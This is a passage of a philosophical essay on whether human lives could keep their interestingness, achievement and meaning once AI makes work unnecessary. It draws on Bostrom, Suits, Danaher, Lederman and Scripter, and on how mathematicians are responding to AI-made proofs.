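This conclusion may be premature. The refugees in Bangladesh felt more valuable to their families when they earned money than when they received it, and a class in literary appreciation would probably not have that effect. But people who grew up without jobs might measure their value in other ways. The more serious limit of a leisure culture is that it depends on hobbies having a point, which deep redundancy puts in doubt.

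Bostrom offers five replies to deep redundancy. The Independent reports that he calls them "five rings of defence". Alexander reads them as answers for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

The innermost ring is pleasure. Bostrom admits that it is intellectually uninteresting, but he thinks it might be the most important thing, and that critics are too quick to imagine an addict on a dirty mattress. Alexander gives a more inviting example, a walk in the woods at sunrise with the joy a person felt when their first child was born. The second ring, which like pleasure requires no physical activity, is what Bostrom calls experience texture. Here the pleasure comes with something worth attending to, such as beauty or an important truth. In some traditional ideas of heaven, for example, the blessed contemplate God and feel love as a result.

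The third ring is activity for its own sake. Alexander pictures a British aristocrat who walks the dog, drinks tea and reads Jane Austen by the fire. He achieves little, and nobody thinks he is cheating. But he isn't striving, and people who want difficulty and the chance of failure will need the outer two rings, artificial purpose and ties to other people.

### Why a machine cannot play your golf for you

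An artificial purpose is a goal that someone adopts to have something to strive for. Bostrom's example is golf. Nobody needs a ball to go into eighteen holes in turn, but people who adopt that goal have something to do for an afternoon. A machine could easily put the ball in the holes, so golf may seem as redundant as everything else.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game, in brief, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His fuller account has four parts: goal, rules, means and attitude. The goal can be described without mentioning the game, such as a golf ball being in a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand. The player uses the means that the rules still allow, and accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

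A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole, which a machine can do for her. She also wants to get it there herself, with a club, under the rules. No machine can do that for her, however advanced, because her own effort is part of the goal. A machine could play its own round and beat her, just as a car can beat a marathon runner. Chess players already live with machines that can beat them. Burke (2026), in *What if Everything Goes Right?*, notes that cheating scandals in chess now involve secret help from a computer. Such help causes a scandal because players care who found the move, not only whether it was good.

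Games give people in a solved world an unlimited supply of things to attempt, but many will feel that the goals are fake. Suits recognized this problem himself. He imagined a Utopia where houses appear on request and a man who misses carpentry builds one anyway, which makes his carpentry a game. At the end of the book, Suits's hero has a vision of what happens next. The Utopians decide that lives made up only of games are hardly worth living, persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better, and outlaw the computers.

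A goal is not fake just because a person chose it, since people also choose careers, and golf takes real skill. But golf lacks the stakes of medical research, where patients die if researchers fail. Bostrom grants that some people will want purposes they did not make up themselves, and he thinks other people can supply them.

Bostrom gives the example of two people, A and B. A cares about B and wants B to have what B wants. B wants A to do a particular thing without help. This gives A a real reason to make the effort, because handing the task to a machine would leave B's wish unsatisfied. The reason comes from what B wants, so A did not invent it.

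Alexander gives the example of a friend who pledges to be sad unless someone else climbs Everest. He finds the device "a little gimmicky", but the bigger problem is that the friend would be practising a kind of emotional blackmail, and the climber could fairly tell them to stop. The friend could easily do so in a plastic world, where anyone with autopotency can switch off their own sadness, so the climb would matter only for as long as the friend chose to stay sad.

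The more natural versions are much more convincing because nobody set them up to solve the purpose problem. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, suggested a wedding speech. A couple who ask a friend to speak may be disappointed to get an AI's speech, even a brilliant one, because they wanted the friend to think about them. The same is true of a handmade present. Bostrom adds traditions, which do not continue if robots perform the rituals, and Alexander mentions a grandmother who hoped that her descendants would remember her. But these obligations are small. Writing a wedding speech can fill a week, and it would take a very large number of such tasks to fill a life, let alone one that medicine had extended to several centuries.

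Bostrom replies that they look small only by comparison with more urgent things. Just as the sun hides the stars during the day, he thinks, pain and injustice now hide many "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. If the urgent problems were gone, it would be right to care more about these values. That is plausible up to a point, since people do attend to subtler things when they are not in trouble. But becoming more sensitive to a value does not make it larger, and someone who had once helped to cure a disease might still notice that the quiet values are smaller.

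These purposes also depend on people continuing to want things from one another, and Bostrom is unsure that they will. AI companions could become more charming than most friends. He wonders whether people prefer human company partly because of how they were raised, and whether a generation raised with AI companions would see that preference as a hang-up.

### Would the games survive, and who would play them?

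Alexander doubts that sport could survive in a world as malleable as Bostrom's. He argues that weightlifting is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict exactly what each person would lift after two years on the perfect programme, the result would depend on who missed the fewest sessions. And if people could redesign their bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one, unless the rules forbade it. Burke sees a similar change in professional chess, which he says has in many ways become a matter of imitating a machine.

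Suits's account contains a partial answer, since players can forbid any advantage they like, as cycling forbids motors. But to forbid bodies that give an unfair advantage, they would have to agree on what a normal body is, and in a plastic world there might be no such thing. This would be a serious problem for the Olympics, but it matters less to friends who play football in the park, since most of them never expected to be champions.

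Alexander prefers setting aside zones without the helpful machines, an idea Bostrom mentions only in passing. A climber who fell there would die, so the stakes would be real. But Alexander sees a problem if the climber is lying in a crevasse and shouts that he has changed his mind. If the machines rescue him, the danger was never real, and if they have promised not to, they must let him die when they could easily save him. A society that wants to restore necessity this way has to decide how many such deaths it will accept.

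Davis rejects the premise as a fantasy in which *Homo sapiens* rules a solved universe with the same biology and desires that evolved on the savanna. She argues that people who could change themselves would do so, and that the far future would belong mostly to other kinds of mind. On that view, asking whether golf would satisfy a person with godlike powers is like asking whether a toddler's toys would satisfy an adult.

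This is probably right as a forecast, and it counts against any detailed picture of life in Bostrom's world. It weakens the argument about striving less, because that argument applies to any being that can get what it wants without trying. Bostrom also has a purpose that does not depend on the forecast. Hammerton quotes his comparison of the book to a "philosophical particle accelerator", in which extreme conditions separate values that are mixed together in ordinary life, such as wanting a healthy heart and wanting to have run the race. If people change themselves, they will also have to choose the changes using the values they already have. For example, someone offered a pill that would stop her caring whether her efforts mattered would have to decide whether to take it while she still cared.

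## What could still give a life worth: interestingness, achievement and meaning

Someone deciding how far to change herself needs to know what she might lose besides pleasure. Her life might stop being interesting, she might never achieve anything, or what she did might mean little. A life can have any one of these three values without the others, though people often confuse them. A spy who fails at every mission has an interesting life. A woman who holds the record for stacking cups has achieved something, though few would call it the meaning of her life. A man who nurses his brother through thirty years of illness may have dull days and a deeply meaningful life.

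### The man who loved table legs

Interestingness is the quality that makes a life worth being interested in, which is different from the feeling of interest. With autopotency, the power to change one's own mind directly, a person could feel interested in anything forever. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, comes close to this. He lives as software, and a program called his exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals. He once spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. Later he wrote more than three hundred comic operas and proved new results in group theory, a branch of algebra. Now he has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

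In *Complex Novelty*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) finds this horrifying. Carving another table leg teaches Peer nothing new, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time".

The trouble with Peer seems to be that his interest no longer depends on what he is interested in. He isn't bored, so the trouble can't lie in how he feels. Ordinary interest fades when there is nothing left to find out, and people move on. Peer would be just as absorbed by paper clips if his exoself chose them. But as one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out, the exoself picks at random, so Peer didn't turn to table legs because he had run out of better things. His life as a whole is far more varied than most.

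It is also unclear whether an uninteresting life harms the person living it. *God mode is boring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates interestingness from happiness by imagining a hundred thousand monks in the highest state of meditative bliss. Nothing happens to them and there is no story to tell about them, but they might not mind. Bostrom warns that interesting times are often horrible to live through. He also thinks that some pleasures hardly wear out. *Book Review* quotes his suggestion that a person's 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

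Bostrom worries that new and important things may run out. A small child discovers that objects fall and that other people have minds, and no adult can make discoveries that large again. A life of several centuries could therefore become less interesting with each decade. The same could happen to a civilisation once it knows the basic laws of nature. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom guesses that the world will be at its most interesting around the arrival of superintelligence. It might stay that way for a decade or so, then become less interesting than even the stagnant periods of history. He compares life after that to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from the same rules.

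Yudkowsky is more hopeful. He grants that learning uses up fun, because nobody can have the same stroke of genius twice. But each insight also brings harder problems within reach, as solving a Rubik's cube prepares someone for group theory. Humans have more ways to enjoy themselves than chimpanzees do, and he expects smarter minds to have even more. He offers the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a computer program of a given size can run before it stops, as suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the supply of fun is endless. No single program can answer this for every size, so there will always be larger programs whose behaviour nobody could have worked out from a summary of the smaller ones.

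It does not quite answer Bostrom, who is worried about importance as well as novelty. Yudkowsky himself notes that 845 times 109 is 92,105, a truth that is new to almost everyone but excites nobody. Bostrom suggests that people who run out of art could adjust their standards so that ever finer differences count as interesting. If they did this often enough, they would end up taking an interest in things as unimportant as the differences between table legs.

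A life can be interesting even if nobody's effort is needed. A person can read, travel and watch what others do. Interesting things could run out if people lived for a very long time or the sciences were finished, but someone who lives eighty or ninety years would be unlikely to exhaust them.

### The achievement gap

AI threatens achievement more, because achievement requires effort by definition. The Irish philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of jobs in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), but he worries about what he calls the achievement gap. He uses the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account, in which a person achieves something when she brings about a valuable result voluntarily and with considerable effort. If a machine produces the result, she has nothing to bring about. A chemist whose employer's AI finds a new drug may keep her salary, but the discovery is not her achievement.

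Danaher considers two remedies. The first is for people to merge with machines to keep up with them, but he dislikes this, mainly because it would tie people to the working life from which automation could free them. He prefers the second, a utopia of games. Some of the games might take place in virtual reality, but chess and sport count too. He calls this world virtual because what happens in it has very few serious consequences, and the players know this. They would still plan, make decisions, show courage and get better at difficult things.

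Knell and Rüther (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, agree with Danaher that automation creates an achievement gap, but they reject his view that games can fill it. If a game's stakes are trivial by definition, playing it cannot produce the valuable result that his own account of achievement requires. They also think automation takes away more than he says. Nobody can sensibly try to do what she knows she has no chance of doing, so automation would also remove any worth there is in trying to do something valuable and failing. Knell and Rüther call this a striving gap.

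They test the games with the story of Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, though it always rolled back down. In their version, the stone rolls down a million times and then stays at the top. Sisyphus now has a reachable goal and an artificial obstacle, as a player of a game does, but his task seems hardly more meaningful.

The comparison with Sisyphus is unfair to games. The gods force him to roll the stone, whereas Suits defined game-playing as voluntary, and Danaher requires achievements to be voluntary too. Rolling a stone also takes little skill. If a mountaineer chose to attempt the same rock face for twenty years and finally climbed it, most people would call that an achievement without asking what reaching the summit was good for. Knell and Rüther could reply that it was an achievement without much meaning. That may be right, but games would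 still fill at least the part of the gap that consists of doing something hard.

Knell and Rüther first suggest giving everyone a small part-time job in care or teaching. This assumes that machines cannot replace people there because machines lack consciousness and empathy, so it shares the weakness of Russell's plan for the caring professions. Their other suggestion, which could last longer, is that people can find meaning in grasping a theory or really listening to a symphony, even though someone else produced it. The philosopher Susan Wolf doubts that merely taking in art is enough, but Knell and Rüther answer that real understanding is hard work, as anyone who has studied a science knows. They admit that people with no taste for science, art or caring for others would lead less meaningful lives than everyone else.

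### Doing good and loving the good

Whether appreciation can be enough depends on what meaning is. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces something of value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that people in a solved world would not meet this condition, because machines would produce everything of value without them. But they could still be virtuous and love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has today. Bostrom asks why that would not make their lives meaningful.

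He calls his own theory "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". The purpose must encompass a large part of a person's life and come from something beyond it. For example, a nun who spends fifty years in prayer may produce little, but she has a purpose that orders her days and that she did not make up. Loving the good could be such a purpose.

Today, a man who says he loves justice but never does anything for it is probably deceiving himself, because justice needs help and someone who loved it would give some. If justice needed no help, his inaction wouldn't suggest that he didn't love it. Bostrom can therefore explain why merely appreciating something looks inadequate now but might not later.

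Metz still seems partly right. Suppose two lifeguards are equally brave and devoted, but one saves forty swimmers over her career while the other works at a beach where nobody ever gets into difficulty. The second is no worse a person, and she may be happier, but it is natural to think the first lifeguard's life meant more. Perhaps loving the good is enough to give a life some meaning, and doing good adds to it. If so, people in a solved world could still find some meaning in loving the good, but they would lack the further meaning that comes from helping people in need.

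Bostrom thinks that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any shortfall in meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh different kinds of value against each other, or systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. As Hammerton allows, Bostrom could reply that he did not set out to write a technical book about value. But he did set out to help people who may have to choose a future, and they would need to know how much pleasure makes up for a given shortfall in meaning.

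### Grief for work that nobody needs

Since ChatGPT came out, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, has had fits of dread about once a week at the thought that everyone may lose their job. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), he concludes that this dread does not reveal an irreparable loss of value.

Lederman starts with discovery, which he grew up thinking of as one of life's great prizes. Discoveries are scarce, because nobody can be the first to see a territory that someone else has already seen. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen, he was devastated to have got there "without the reward of priority". If machines make every discovery first, people can no longer live for discovery. But Lederman imagines learning that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Nobody would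 think Fleming's life any worse for it, because his discovery mattered for what it brought about.

The example shows that being first is unimportant, but it leaves open whether being needed matters. The alien never sent penicillin to Earth, so the patients still needed Fleming. An AI that found the drug before him would also have cured them first, so they would not have needed him.

Lederman discusses being needed separately, calling it service. He thinks meeting other people's needs is clearly good in itself, so its end would be a real loss. But he doesn't think we would be worse off overall, because most work is bad, and love, friendship and new kinds of art would more than compensate. He also sees a strange narcissism in regretting the end of disease because it deprives someone of the chance to be a hero. Lederman gives no method for reaching this overall judgement, so Hammerton's complaint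 about Bostrom applies to him too.

He concludes that his dread is a kind of grief. In Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's family live, the dialects have words for every phase of the chestnut. Above one village, each hundred yards of the walk to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up and never learn the names. The old people grieve the loss, but they do not want to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal. So a person can reasonably mourn something and still think the world is better without it.

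One reader objected in the comments that most people cannot find real meaning in projects that serve no need, even if academics can. Lederman replied that academics are often worse at this than others because they love their jobs. Another reader, four years into retirement, said they were happy with films, books and video games and were not looking for meaning.

Lederman finds little consolation. He expects some truths to remain worth understanding even if a machine discovers them first, but he was trained "to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it". As a minor contributor to philosophy, he can now follow enough of what the best minds are doing to feel part of a joint effort. He also fears losing that feeling, because he might not be able to follow what the machines are doing.

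### Substitutes out of reach

Lederman thinks the next generation will know how to live without work, though he is not sure that he would. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter 2026) considers people in his position during the transition, when some have lost their work and many others still have theirs. Optimists such as Danaher and the economist Daniel Susskind say that displaced workers can find meaning elsewhere, perhaps of a better kind. Susskind adds that work matters so much only because of how society is now arranged. Scripter agrees, but thinks this counts against the optimists, because the people who lose their jobs will be living in the present society, where work gives people status, routine and a chance to contribute. In a society that treats a good job as a reward for merit, people who lose theirs may come to see themselves as losers.

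Scripter describes a further obstacle, which he calls the accessibility problem. Substitutes for work may exist, and may even be better than work, but still be of no use to a particular displaced worker. He argues that people build up meaning over years, and he draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of ground projects, the undertakings that give someone a reason to go on living. A long-haul trucker may have formed his habits, friendships and idea of himself around life on the road. If self-driving trucks replace him, choirs and chess clubs will still exist, but they will have no connection with the life he has made.

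He coins two terms for what AI could do to such people. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, and a "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a trade. AI could cause both at once, so quickly that people would have little time to adapt and on such a scale that there would be few similar jobs to move into. A basic income would pay the trucker's rent but would not give him a new ground project.

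The size of the problem depends on how many workers resemble the trucker, which Scripter does not measure. The Americans who gained purpose by retiring had mostly left jobs they disliked, which fits his view, since they had built less of their identity around work. If people build up meaning over years, as his theory holds, someone who grew up without jobs could build it around a garden or a football team. The accessibility problem is therefore a good reason to slow the transition, as Scripter would like, but it gives little reason never to complete it.

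### What mathematicians still value

Mathematicians are already going through this kind of transition. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) lists more results from the following months, including two in code-breaking from Anthropic and ten in mathematics from OpenAI.

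Baker (2026) reports in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that students and untenured researchers are understandably "freaking out". He thinks mathematicians do not agree on whether their goal is to discover new mathematics or to foster human understanding of it. They hardly needed to agree while only humans could do either. The International Congress of Mathematicians discussed the question in July, in a session that Quanta Magazine published as *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026).

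Some mathematicians value the activity itself. *Math after AI* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes the feeling of exploring the unknown with nothing but one's mind, and says that probably no one would stay in the profession without enjoying the process. According to an essay in Boston Review, the Belgian mathematician Pierre Deligne chose research when he learned that he could earn his living by playing. People can still play at mathematics when AI can do it too, but they may no longer be able to earn a living that way. The play may also feel different, because working on a problem that a machine could quickly solve is more like doing a crossword than exploring the unknown.

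Others put understanding first. Collas (2026) returns to the Fields medalist William Thurston, who thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. On that view, a machine's proof gives people more to understand, but they have to be able to understand it. Vishnoi, in *The Branch and the Wish*, warns that the ability to check a proof comes from a long apprenticeship and cannot simply be preserved after machines have taken over everything else. This is Russell's enfeeblement within a single profession. If students no longer prove things for themselves, eventually few people may be able to follow what the machines have proved.

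STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, so the rule doesn't reserve proving for humans, but it does ensure that at least one human can explain the result.

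By Bradford's standard, understanding a machine's proof can be an achievement. It takes effort, the reader chooses to do it, and the valuable result is the understanding itself, which no machine can yet put into her head. A student who grasps Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has achieved something, even though Euclid got there first. But understanding a proof is usually a smaller achievement than finding one, because it mostly benefits the reader and the people she teaches, while whoever finds a proof gives it to everyone.

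The video rule makes understanding matter to more people, much as Bostrom's B gives A a reason to act. If a conference wants a human to explain a result, a machine cannot take that person's place. But the committee also seems to want the videos for a practical purpose, to expose papers that their authors do not understand. If machines became better at judging and explaining papers, the only reason left for the videos would be a preference for hearing from a person. A doctoral student who chose mathematics to prove theorems might accept that understanding is an achievement and still find it a poor substitute, as Lederman does in philosophy.
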